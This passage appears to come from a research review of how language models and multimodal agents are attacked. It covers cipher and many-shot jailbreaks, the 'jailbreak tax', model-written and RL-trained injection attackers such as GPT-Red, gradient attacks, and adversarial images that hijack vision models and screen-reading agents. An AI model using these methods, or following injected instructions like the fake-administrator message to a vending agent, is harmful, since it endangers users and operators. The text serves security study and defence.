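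The easy cipher is also evidence that computational overload isn't the whole explanation. GPT-4o decoded it 98% of the time, so reading it can't have been very demanding, yet using the cipher raised the share of requests the model answered from zero to 40%. Mismatched generalisation explains this more naturally.

Wei and colleagues predicted that later models would learn to read a letter-shifting cipher that GPT-4 usually couldn't. GPT-4o decoded it 98% of the time, and the attack succeeded on 24% of requests, compared with 16% for GPT-4 in the earlier study. The encoding that GPT-4 could already read worked on only 10% of requests to GPT-4o. Handa and colleagues think such low rates suggest that developers added common encodings to safety training. That is plausible, but different versions of the attack succeeded 6% to 34% of the time on GPT-4, so the two studies are hard to compare.

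The pattern has continued with newer models. In *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, Rivasseau (2026) tested five samples per model and reported that an attack produced only gibberish on models of the GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 generation but worked on some later ones.

### Learning from hundreds of examples

In-context learning can also make a model vulnerable to attacks that contain no code. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker fills the prompt with a made-up conversation in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, then adds the real question. The model must be able to learn from these examples and have a context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) long enough to hold them. A typical context window held about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, according to Anthropic's research summary, *Many-shot jailbreaking*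 (2024). By the following year, some models could take in a million or more.

The full study, by Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, found that five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0 but that 256 worked consistently. They measured the model's loss on a harmful reply, which falls as the reply becomes more likely. With n examples in the prompt, its average followed a power law:

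E[−log P(harmful reply)] = C·n^(−α) + K

Here C sets the starting level, K is the level the curve approaches as n grows, and α determines how quickly the model learns from the examples. If K is zero, halving the left-hand side takes 2^(1/α) times as many examples, which is 16 times as many when α is 0.25 and four times as many when α is 0.5. In the Claude 2.0 family, larger models tended to have a higher α, so an attacker needed fewer examples to break them.

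The same formula shows why ordinary safety training didn't solve the problem. It made a harmful reply less likely at the start but didn't reduce α. If training doubles C while α stays at 0.5, an attacker needs four times as many examples to reach the same probability, which helps only until that many examples fit into the context window. Anil and colleagues found that learning on harmless tasks also follows power laws, which suggests that developers may struggle to remove the weakness without damaging a useful ability. Anthropic had more success changing the prompt before the model sees it, which in one case cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) proposes adding one fixed example of safe behaviour to counteract what the model has learned from the harmful ones.

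The attack doesn't require an especially powerful model, however. In one test, about 128 examples were enough to make all five models, including the small Mistral 7B, give undesirable answers to questions about personality. Results on other small models are mixed. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same power law in Llama 3.1 8B, while *PANDAS* (2025) found that adding examples didn't consistently help against models with about 8 billion parameters. *PANDAS* suggests that these models retain less of a long prompt than larger ones do, or that their safety training included attacks of a particular length. The two studies may also have measured different things, since the probability of a harmful reply can rise steadily long before it is high enough to affect the success rate.

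### How much ability a jailbroken model keeps

Even when a jailbreak works, it can make the model worse at the task. Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured it for Anthropic with 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers. They applied the jailbreaks to harmless questions from five multiple-choice benchmarks, mostly in biology, and compared each model's accuracy with its normal score:

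tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy with the jailbreak) / normal accuracy

A determined attacker would try several ways of prompting for an answer, so each jailbreak was scored by its best result from ten prompting methods. The jailbreaks reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's performance by 33.1% on average (20.4 percentage points), but reduced Claude Opus 4.6's by only 7.7% (7.1 points) when it could think at maximum effort.

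Multiple-choice scores can understate the loss, because a model that understood nothing would still guess some answers correctly. With four options per question, guessing scores about 25%, so a fall from 65% to 45% is a tax of 31% but removes half of the model's advantage over guessing. This probably matters most for the weaker models, which lost the most accuracy.

Much of the difference between models under cipher jailbreaks came from decoding. In transcripts from Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 on GPQA Diamond, Zhu and colleagues found that decoding the question successfully correlated strongly with task performance (r = 0.79). Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. For jailbreaks without ciphers, the jailbreak tax (the loss in task performance a jailbreak causes) dropped sharply between Haiku 4.5 and the next model, Sonnet 4, and stayed below 10% for stronger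 models. For complex ciphers, it fell more gradually as capability increased.

The comparison between Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 partly reflects thinking time. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 its maximum thinking effort because without it, the model's normal scores were well below those Anthropic had published. The extra thinking substantially reduced the tax.

The tax was also higher on tasks that required more reasoning. Averaged across the models, it was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on a biology test that relies mostly on recall. This pattern is tentative because it is based on only five benchmarks. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training by 40%. The 7.7% figure may therefore greatly underestimate the loss on long tasks.

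A model can have a low jailbreak tax and still be hard to jailbreak. The study measured the loss of performance separately from whether a jailbreak gets past a model's safeguards, using harmless questions that the models had no reason to refuse. Suppose a jailbreak works on a weak model half the time and leaves it with 67% of its ability, but works on a strong model only 5% of the time and leaves it with 92%. The strong model has the lower jailbreak tax, but the jailbreak is a tenth as likely to work on it. Zhu and colleagues note that most of their 28 jailbreaks don't defeat the classifiers Anthropic currently uses to protect its models.

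## How much does the attacker's own capability matter?

An attacker can use a language model to write attacks and revise them based on earlier failures. A target that resists attacks from a weak model may fail against those from a stronger one, so its measured resistance depends partly on which model writes the attacks.

### One model attacking another

Panfilov and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) tested more than 500 pairs of models in which one model attacked the other. They used four jailbreak methods in which the attacker writes prompts meant to make the target answer a harmful request. The requests came from HarmBench. The attacker had up to 25 tries at each, which raises the success rate considerably.

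Attackers with higher MMLU-Pro scores succeeded more often. Success also fell quickly once the target was more capable than the attacker. Panfilov and colleagues describe this with a curve based on the capability gap, g, which is positive when the attacker is the stronger model and negative when the target is. A straight line through the success rates would eventually go below 0% or above 100%, so they fitted the line to the logit, the logarithm of the odds of success:

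ln(ASR / (1 − ASR)) = a + b·g

Solving for the attack success rate gives an S-shaped curve:

ASR = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + b·g)))

Here, a sets the success rate when the two models are equally capable, and b sets how steeply that rate changes with the capability gap. With the invented values a = −1 and b = 2, the attacker succeeds 27% of the time when the models are equally capable, 73% when it is one unit ahead, and 5% when it is one unit behind. Falling a second unit behind lowers success by only about four more percentage points, because the rate is already close to zero.

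The relationship between the gap and the target's vulnerability had an R² of 0.83, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Four early Llama models don't fit the pattern. The formula has no term for safety training, so a model that received unusually heavy safety training, or hardly any, can lie far from the curve. Safety training may also explain part of the curve, because more capable targets tend to be newer and their developers have had more time to learn how to make them refuse. Attacks written in ciphers that only a strong model can read are another exception, since a more capable target can be more vulnerable to them.

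Scores on MMLU-Pro's social-science questions predicted how well a model attacked better than scores on its science and engineering questions did. This makes sense if the attacks work largely by persuasion. But a model that does well in one subject usually does well in others, so the comparison can't show that knowing more psychology makes a model a better attacker.

### Will people become too weak to attack models?

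Panfilov and colleagues use the curve to forecast that human attackers may become ineffective as models improve, because human capability stays roughly the same and the gap steadily shifts in the models' favor.

The forecast assumes that a person's ability can be measured on the same scale as a model's, that people's success follows a curve fitted to attacks by models, and that the curve holds for targets stronger than any in the study. The first assumption is doubtful, because a test of academic knowledge measures little of what makes someone good at deception. People also share tricks and can use models. A person who directs a strong model is at least as capable an attacker as that model, so the forecast concerns only people working alone.

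Some recent results fit the forecast. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks from Gray Swan's public contest now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But these were old attacks replayed on new models, and people attacking the new models directly might do better.

### Stronger attackers and indirect injection

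The capability-gap curve describes jailbreaks and may not apply to indirect prompt injection. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind call the two fundamentally different problems. A jailbreaker can often argue with the target over several messages, while an indirect attacker usually has to put everything into one piece of text. For the indirect attacker, persuasion could matter less than making the text look like part of the target's task. In the Gray Swan contest, targets' general capability also barely predicted how often they resisted injection.

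Kurakin and colleagues tested stronger attackers directly on injection, using 100 scenarios built from 249 simulated tools. In one, an agent books a tutoring session for its user, and the booking tool's reply contains an injection meant to make the agent record someone's vital signs in a health tracker. The attacker's goal was always a tool call unrelated to the user's task. The call didn't have to be harmful, so refusal training should have little effect on the results, as in the test by Li and colleagues. An attack counted as successful only if the agent's next action called the right tool with almost exactly the right details.

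Teams of agents wrote the attacks. Each agent tried an injection and revised it after seeing how the target responded. Agents could post notes for their teammates and look up the best attempts so far. When the researchers used more capable models as attackers, every target's resistance fell significantly. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that highly capable models are especially good at coordinating this kind of search.

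The finding that capable models make better attackers seems to hold for injection too. The idea that capable targets are safer has less support. The open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-4.1-Flash resisted injection poorly despite high scores on ordinary benchmarks. The four Gemini versions tested ran without the protections Google adds outside the model, so Google's products may be harder to attack.

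### When the attacker computes the text

An attacker who has a model's weights can use gradients to find which tokens to change, so they mainly need computing power rather than clever wording. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) measures how much computing power it takes to attack two families of open-weight models: Pythia, built for research, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5, with 0.5 to 14 billion.

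Most of the tests were classification tasks, such as deciding whether an email is spam. The attacker added a string of tokens to the input to make the model change its answer. The main white-box attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses gradients to find promising changes to single tokens, keeps the best one, and repeats. The researchers also tried random tokens and BEAST, a search that doesn't use gradients. They counted only examples that the model had classified correctly before the attack, so that its ordinary mistakes wouldn't distort the measure of its robustness.

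Size alone did not reliably protect models. When Pythia models judged whether film reviews were positive, GCG succeeded nearly 100% of the time on the smallest and less than 20% of the time on the largest. But on the spam task, one model was more than 50 times as large as another and still easier to fool. Size made no clear difference when the models compared the lengths of two words. The results for Qwen's classifiers were also mixed. In a separate test of whether Qwen's chat models would refuse harmful requests, larger models consistently resisted attacks better, but these models had already had safety training. Howe and colleagues think that larger models learn more from each example of such training.

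They tested this idea with adversarial training. In each round, they attacked the current model, added the attacked examples to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation overall, because each round required more. Training didn't increase the advantage of large models that had started out more robust.

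The protection also carried over to some attacks that weren't used in training. Training against GCG helped models of all sizes resist BEAST, a weaker attack. When the attacker moved the string from the end of the input to slightly before it, large models kept most of their protection and small ones kept less. No model reliably resisted a string at the beginning.

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues calculated how much computation an attacker needs to reach a success rate of 2% after the defender has spent a given amount on adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the relationship for each model is roughly a straight line, which means that

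A = k·Dˢ

where A is the attacker's computation, D is the defender's, k is a constant for that model and s is the slope of the line. If s were 1, doubling the defender's computation would force the attacker to double too. The slope was below 1 for every model size. With an illustrative slope of 0.5, doubling the defender's computation would raise the attacker's by only 41%, so an attacker who also doubled would come out ahead.

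For any given amount of training compute used by the defender, the attacker needed more compute to attack larger models. Howe and colleagues conclude that defenders could have the advantage in the long run if this trend continues beyond the sizes they tested. The defender also trains a model only once, while an attacker using GCG as the researchers ran it has to compute a new string for each input.

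These results are about classifiers much smaller than today's best models, and it's easier to flip a yes-or-no answer than to make an agent complete a task. Kurakin and colleagues cite 2026 work that found gradient-based attacks on text less effective against larger and more recent models. Attackers that write in ordinary language may therefore be more useful against those models.

### Training a model to attack

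Developers and researchers can also train a model to find attacks, usually with reinforcement learning. *PISmith* (2026) describes a simple version. The attacking model writes an injection, the target processes it, and the attacking model gets a reward of 1 if the target's response follows the injection and 0 if it doesn't. This training needs only black-box access to the target, so it works on closed models too.

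Such training can improve an attacker without making it larger. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to attack other models. The best version trained against Qwen3-8B itself had an average success rate of 37.8% on kinds of goals it hadn't trained on, compared with 20.9% for the original model. An MMLU-Pro score can therefore be a poor guide to how dangerous a model is as an attacker. The gain in success rate may be somewhat inflated, because the paper reports the best of several saved versions.

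The method stops working when the target is too strong. Training of this kind typically reinforces attempts that beat their group's average, so the attacker learns nothing from a group in which every attempt scores 0. If each attempt has a one-in-1,000 chance of success and each group contains 16 attempts, only about 1.6% of groups will contain a success to learn from.

RL-Hammer, an attacker from 2025, deals with this by training against a weak target and a strong one together, so that it gets some early successes from the weak one. Kurakin and colleagues report that it worked on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which were among the best models at the time. But *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that neither RL-Hammer nor the method from *PISmith* found any successful attacks on the frontier models it tested, probably because those models were newer and more resistant.

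### GPT-Red and human attackers

By December 2025, OpenAI was using reinforcement learning to look for attacks on the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas (OpenAI, *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025). GPT-Red, from July 2026, is a much larger effort. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-Red* that OpenAI started with GPT-5.5 and trained it with about as much computation as it had used for reinforcement learning on its recent production models.

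GPT-Red learned through self-play, training at the same time as the defenders it attacked. It could edit one tool response or a few unprotected files, test drafts on the defender and then submit a final attack. GPT-Red earned a reward if the attack succeeded, and the defender earned one for resisting it and finishing its original task. As the defenders improved, old attacks stopped working and GPT-Red had to find new ones. Self-play also reduces the problem of a target too strong for the attacker to learn from, because the defenders start out weaker and improve along with the attacker.

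Wallace and colleagues found that when an attacker trained against defenders that were also improving, its later versions did better against almost every version of the defender. An attacker trained against a fixed defender did well mainly against that model. Practising against several defenders also helped, because an attacker with only one often settled on a narrow set of tricks.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios from the Gray Swan contest and people in 13%, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and better when it could test its attacks on the target first. GPT-Red did better still. Since GPT-Red began as GPT-5.5, much of that last gain probably came from its training in how to attack.

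The comparison with people is harder to interpret. OpenAI describes the result as a share of scenarios, while Wallace and colleagues describe it as an average attack success rate. If a scenario counts as broken after a single success, the side with more attempts has an advantage. Dziemian and colleagues report that GPT-5.1 received fewer attempts than the other models in the contest. Wallace and colleagues also note that GPT-Red isn't better than people at everything, because people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it would miss.

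GPT-Red also attacked a real AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After receiving a description of the agent and practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. The attack worked by posing as a message from a trusted administrator. In another test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to make a coding agent leak data in ten scenarios. They progressed at a similar rate on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

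The attacker used in a test strongly affects how safe a model looks. GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained on attacks from GPT-Red, resisted every human attack in the contest's dataset except one that the grader had scored wrongly. On harder tests held out of training, including GPT-Red's strongest attacks and unfamiliar kinds of task, it resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, depending on the test.

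Trained attackers can also distort comparisons between companies' models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that comparisons using Shade need caution because Gray Swan trained it against Claude models. A different model might look safer than Claude only because Shade was never trained against it. Other researchers can seldom check such results, because most developers of these attackers keep them private to prevent misuse. Kurakin and colleagues found only one adaptive attacker that they could download and run, Siren, and it rarely succeeded even against an earlier generation of models.

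## What can an attacker with the weights do to a multimodal model?

Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, tried to plant instructions in pictures and recordings that a user would later ask a chatbot about. They tested two open-weight models, LLaVA, which accepts images, and PandaGPT, which also accepts sound. They first wrote the instruction on the image or spoke it in the recording, but this failed on both models. They noted that it might work on models trained to read text in images or obey spoken commands. Newer models are easier to attack without access to their weights. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) reports success rates above 82% for black-box visual injection on several recent open-weight models.

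The user might receive such a picture by email or find it on a website. Even a chatbot with no internet access is exposed, because the user uploads the picture. The attacker has the model's weights but can't see or control the user's conversation with it.

### The gap between images and words

Bagdasaryan and colleagues next considered altering an image so that its internal representation would match that of a written instruction. The language model would then receive the same vectors it would get if someone had typed the instruction. Matching the two proved difficult, and they blamed the "modality gap".

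Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, described this gap in models such as CLIP, which has one encoder for images and another for text. CLIP learns to match each image with its caption by comparing their vectors, but image vectors and text vectors still end up in separate regions of their shared space. Liang and colleagues found that an untrained network puts all its outputs in a narrow cone, so the two encoders' outputs start far apart, and training then keeps them apart. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) reviews other proposed causes, including insufficient training and problems in the training data.

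LLaVA's image encoder comes from CLIP, but its word embeddings come from a separate language model. Nobody trained the two to give similar vectors, which also makes it harder to match an image to a written instruction. PandaGPT's encoder compresses a whole picture or recording into one vector, the size of a single text token, which leaves little room for a sentence. Even a perfect match would have replaced the picture's content with the instruction, so the model could no longer have answered questions about the picture.

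Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, also failed to match images to text in informal tests. Later work suggests that the gap hinders only some methods. Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Unaligning Everything*, report a 100% success rate at matching image embeddings to those of unrelated text in joint image-text models, using barely noticeable changes to the images. Geng, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Con Instruction*, matched images to a language model's own word embeddings. When they measured the mismatch only by the distance between vectors, or only by the angle, fewer than 3% of their jailbreaks worked on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA. With both measures, 28% to 33% worked. Their task was easier in one respect, because they started from random noise and didn't need to preserve a picture.

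### Choosing the answer in advance

The method that worked for Bagdasaryan and colleagues ignores the image's representation and considers only what the model writes. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ that minimises

L(M(q, x + δ), y*)

Here x is the original image, q is the user's question, and δ contains a small change to each pixel value. M(q, x + δ) is the model's output, a probability for every possible next token, and y* is the text the attacker wants. L is the cross-entropy, which measures how unlikely the model finds that text:

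L = −Σₜ log P(y*ₜ | q, x + δ, y*₍<ₜ₎)

The formula uses the probability that the model gives each target token y*ₜ after the question, the altered image and the earlier target tokens. Suppose the target has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The loss is then −ln(0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1), or about 4.6. If the attacker raises all three probabilities to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.3, and the model will write the whole target about 73% of the time.

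The attacker computes the gradient of the loss, moves each pixel value slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Since the attacker doesn't know the user's question, Bagdasaryan and colleagues used plausible ones instead. *Attention Hijacking* (2026) sets out essentially the same objective and explicitly aims for one image to work with different questions.

This method can make a model output a fixed text, such as a phishing message, but only in reply to the question about the image. To influence the rest of the conversation, Bagdasaryan and colleagues used a technique they call dialogue poisoning, in which the fixed text is a statement that the model will follow a certain instruction. Because a chatbot's replies become part of its input on later turns, the instruction is then in the conversation as ordinary text. In one example, LLaVA went on to talk like a pirate while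 still answering questions about the picture.

In dialogue poisoning, the image only has to get the instruction into the model's first reply. The model then has to understand the instruction, keep track of it and act on it, as with any other. For this reason, Bagdasaryan and colleagues say that the model's ability to follow instructions, not the injection method, limits the attack's success. They expected more complex models to follow more sophisticated injected instructions. A practical weakness of the attack is that the user can see the instruction in the first reply.

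The paper gives proof-of-concept examples and doesn't measure success rates. It also sets no limit on how much an image can change, so the examples don't show how well the attack works when it has to be inconspicuous.

### Why pixels are easier to optimise than words

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, each with 256 possible levels, so there are about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷ possible images. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) compares this with the number of possible texts that take up as many tokens as the image. In MiniGPT-4, another early VLM, such an image takes up 32 tokens. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10¹²⁸ possible texts of 32 words.

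The number of possible images wouldn't help an attacker who had to guess. It helps one with gradients, because tiny changes to many values can add up to a large effect. If gᵢ is the gradient of the loss for pixel value i, and no value may change by more than a small amount ε, the attacker can lower the loss by roughly

ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g₁₅₀,₅₂₈|)

All 150,528 values can contribute to this sum, even if no single change is visible. Replacing a word, however, is a large change, and a gradient predicts the effects of large changes poorly, so the attacker has to test many replacements.

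*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) compared text and image attacks, using the methods available at the time to try to make models write toxic words. The stronger text attack could change up to 30 tokens. When these came after the user's question, it succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, 61% on LLaMA and 8% on Vicuna, which had some safety training. The image attack succeeded 100% of the time on every multimodal model tested. Several of those models used Vicuna as their language model, so the same kind of training that stopped most text attacks did not stop the image attacks.

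Vicuna's resistance to the text attacks didn't prove that it was robust. Carlini and colleagues built a set of test problems on GPT-2 for which a brute-force search had already found a successful text. The stronger attack solved only 11% of them, or 31% when given ten times as many tokens. The attacks often missed texts that worked, and the researchers conjectured that better methods would find them.

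A better method, GCG, soon appeared, and Bailey and colleagues compared it with adversarial images on the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA. Their three goals were to make the model output an exact sentence, copy the user's input into a correctly formatted email command, and comply with harmful requests. In the table, a limit of 8/255 means no colour value could change by more than 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

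| Attack | Exact sentence | Leak of the user's input | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original image) | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Image, limit 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Image, limit 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 76% |
| Image, limit 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 92% |
| Image, limit 32/255 | 100% | 96% | 90% |
| Text (GCG) | 13.5% | 0% | 82% |

GCG worked nearly as well as the images for jailbreaks, which supports the conjecture by Carlini and colleagues. An attacker who wants a jailbreak mainly has to get the model to start complying, because it will often continue by itself. The images had a much larger advantage when the output had to be exact. With GCG, most responses contained the target sentence but then added wrong tokens, so the researchers counted them as failures. The images also worked with user questions that Bailey and colleagues hadn't used when making the images.

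Qi and colleagues found that a single image could work as a general jailbreak. They optimised it to make MiniGPT-4 produce 66 hateful sentences, but it also raised the model's compliance with requests about violence and crime from 50% to between 80% and 87%, depending on how much the image was allowed to change. An equivalent text attack took about 12 times as much computation and ended with a worse loss on the target sentences. The researchers warn that better text methods could narrow this gap.

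### Images that succeed where instructions fail

Qi and colleagues compare their attack to prompt tuning, in which developers adapt a model by optimising vectors at the start of its input, without changing its weights. These vectors, called a soft prompt, needn't correspond to any words. An outsider can't insert vectors directly into someone else's chatbot but can supply an image, which the encoder turns into vectors.

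Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, used this idea to control how a model answers questions about a picture without dictating the answers. For each of 15 images, ChatGPT wrote 100 questions and answered them in a way that suited an attacker, for example in Spanish, with a political slant or with a link at the end. The researchers optimised the image on 40% of these pairs, with the same kind of loss that Bagdasaryan and colleagues used, and tested it on the rest. Because the training answers were about the picture, the image did not make the model give a fixed reply. A judge rated about 96% of the model's responses relevant, so a user would have less reason to be suspicious than with dialogue poisoning.

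The next table compares these images with ordinary text instructions asking for the same thing. The limit on changes to the images was 32/255.

| Attacker's goal | MiniGPT-4: text / image | LLaVA: text / image | InstructBLIP: text / image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in Spanish | 79% / 80% | 1% / 21% | 1% / 37% |
| Answer in French | 77% / 79% | 8% / 31% | 5% / 36% |
| Add an investment advert | 36% / 51% | 9% / 33% | 1% / 49% |
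| Add a malicious link | 11% / 22% | 9% / 25% | 1% / 31% |
| Take a positive tone | 61% / 44% | 68% / 41% | 36% / 43% |
| Favour the Democrats | 15% / 38% | 37% / 15% | 10% / 37% |

LLaVA almost never answered in Spanish when given a text instruction to do so, but it did 21% of the time when given an optimised image. The images also worked better than text instructions for French, adverts and links on all three models. But a text instruction to be positive worked on LLaVA 68% of the time, while the images worked only 41% of the time.

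Zhang and colleagues conjecture that LLaVA's training on image descriptions suppressed abilities of its underlying language model, Llama 2, and that the images recovered them. This is plausible, since an image doesn't change the weights and so can't have taught the model Spanish. But the comparison also favoured the images, because the researchers optimised each image on dozens of examples and tested only a single, unoptimised wording of the text instruction. A better wording might have closed some of the gap.

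The attack's success also depends on the choice of training answers. Bailey and colleagues had earlier optimised images to make LLaVA respond as if it had read a prompt claiming that the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome. The prompt worked on all 20 test questions. The images worked on 85% of them with no limit on the changes, 40% with a limit of 32/255 and 5% with a limit of 8/255. An image that imitates the model's response to a prompt can't be expected to outperform that prompt. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by using answers from ChatGPT, which follows instructions much better than LLaVA.

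An attacker with the weights can partly make up for a model's poor instruction following by optimising an image to directly raise the probability of the output they want. The model then doesn't have to read and obey an instruction, but it still needs the skill to produce that output. When Carlini and colleagues used an image to get advice on committing a crime, the advice was poor, probably because the model wasn't capable of better.

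These attacks also work less well when the attacker can make only small changes to the image or when the image goes through ordinary processing. On MiniGPT-4, lowering the limit on changes to each pixel from 32/255 to 16/255 reduced the success rate for a positive tone from 44% to 26%, compared with 18% for unaltered images. JPEG compression reduced it to 23%. An attack concentrated in a visible patch still succeeded 52% of the time after compression, so an attacker can get around this defence if the image doesn't have to look normal.

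### Larger models and images that carry instructions

*Con Instruction* tested whether larger models resist optimised images better. Geng and colleagues turned each harmful request into an image whose vectors resembled those of the written request, then gave the model only that image. They needed access to the image encoder, the layers connecting it to the language model, and the word embeddings, but not to the rest of the language model. They call this "gray-box" access.

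The results below are for AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. "Recognised" means the model's response showed it had understood the request, even if it refused. An attack counted as successful if at least one of five responses was harmful.

| Model | Typed request: success | Image: recognised | Image: success |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B | 15.6% | 42.7% | 27.5% |
| LLaVA 13B | 2.7% | 91.7% | 74.2% |
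| InternVL 13B | 8.5% | 80.6% | 30.9% |
| InternVL 34B | 4.3% | 86.2% | 42.7% |

In both families, the larger model was better at refusing typed requests but more vulnerable to the images. Much of the difference in vulnerability between the LLaVA models arose because the larger one recognised more of the requests in the images. Dividing the attack's success rate by the recognition rate suggests that the attack worked on 64% of the requests the smaller model recognised and 81% of those the larger one recognised. On a second set of 500 questions, this share was about 70% for both models, so recognition explains the whole difference there.

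Safety training that worked on text did not carry over well to images, much as it often fails to carry over to ciphers. Geng and colleagues trained a classifier to detect harmful requests from the activations of the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA. With activations from the best layer, it was right on 87% of typed requests but only 72% of the image versions.

The evidence about size comes from only two pairs of models. The two InternVL models had similar success rates on the second set of questions (35% and 37%). The researchers also stopped optimising at a different point for the smaller and larger model in each pair, so the images may not have matched the text equally well. When they added harmless-looking text that encouraged detailed answers, the gap between the LLaVA models on AdvBench shrank to nine percentage points (72% and 81%). They tested no model larger than 34 billion parameters and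 warn that the trend might not continue.

Capability matters here because the model has to interpret the instruction in the image. It matters less when the attacker optimises directly for a chosen output, as Carlini and colleagues did with a 100% success rate on every model they tested.

### Newer models and agents that read the screen

Most of these success rates come from models released in 2023 or soon after, and even some recent studies use those models. In *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) altered images so that a model would answer a different question from the one the user had asked. They report a success rate of 99% when they optimised the image on the target model, but that comparison used only versions of MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP. Visible text instructions in the image succeeded less than 10% of the time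 on every model tested. Such instructions had also failed for Bagdasaryan and colleagues.

Yang and colleagues targeted the model's middle layers, which combine the image with the question. But on the model they optimised against, targeting the early, middle or late layers succeeded 100% of the time, so the details of the method hardly matter when an attacker has full access to an old model.

Newer models are still vulnerable to these attacks. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) altered pictures so that small models would describe something else, such as an ambulance instead of a tank. With larger changes, this worked more than 45% of the time on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B. Qwen2.5-VL-3B resisted small changes better but became increasingly vulnerable as larger changes were allowed. These attacks aimed to make the models misidentify what was in the pictures and contained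 no instructions, so they are only indirect evidence about prompt injection.

*Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) gives more direct evidence that access to the weights matters. The researchers attacked several multimodal models, including Qwen2.5-VL, first with gradients and then using only the probabilities of the models' answers. The attack without gradients did significantly worse. Qwen2.5-VL's standard image-processing code blocks gradients, so the researchers had to write an equivalent version that didn't.

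An altered image is more dangerous to a computer-use agent, which looks at screenshots and decides what to click or type. However, an attacker usually controls only part of the screen and may not know where that part will appear. Bailey and colleagues tested these limits on LLaVA. A patch in a fixed position that covered 7% of the image made the model write an exact sentence 95% of the time. When the position varied, the patch had to cover 51% of the image to reach 98%. Making the model leak the user's input was harder. Even a moving patch that covered about 80% of the image succeeded only 36% of the time.

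Researchers have since designed attacks for these conditions. *MIP against Agent* (2025) aimed for patches that would work with new user requests and screen layouts. In a test for *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), researchers optimised a banner on a medical website against UI-TARS-1.5-7B, an open-weight model for operating computers. They wanted the model to click the link to a particular drug instead of the link to a natural-products database, and to falsely explain that the drug was classed as a natural product. Such an explanation could mislead a user who checks the agent's reasoning.

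*Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) considers an attacker who supplies just one image, such as a product thumbnail or profile photo, to someone else's website. This attacker can't edit the page's code, add text or observe the agent as it runs. The attacker could be a seller on an online marketplace who wants shopping agents to choose a particular product.

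Even if an attacker makes a model write the intended words, the agent does harm only if software converts them into an action and the action works. *AgentHijack* (2026) therefore counts an attack as successful only if the computer ends up in the state the attacker wanted, for example with a changed configuration file or a stopped service. In its main experiments, the researchers optimised each patch on the same model that the agent used. A real attacker could do this only if the agent ran on an open-weight model and the attacker knew which one.

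## When is text written in an image enough?

An attacker without access to a model's weights can still write words on a picture. Early attacks of this kind contained no instructions. In 2021, Goh and colleagues showed that a misleading written label could make CLIP classify a picture by the label instead of by what the picture showed (summarised in *QuISE*, 2026). Researchers call this a typographic attack.

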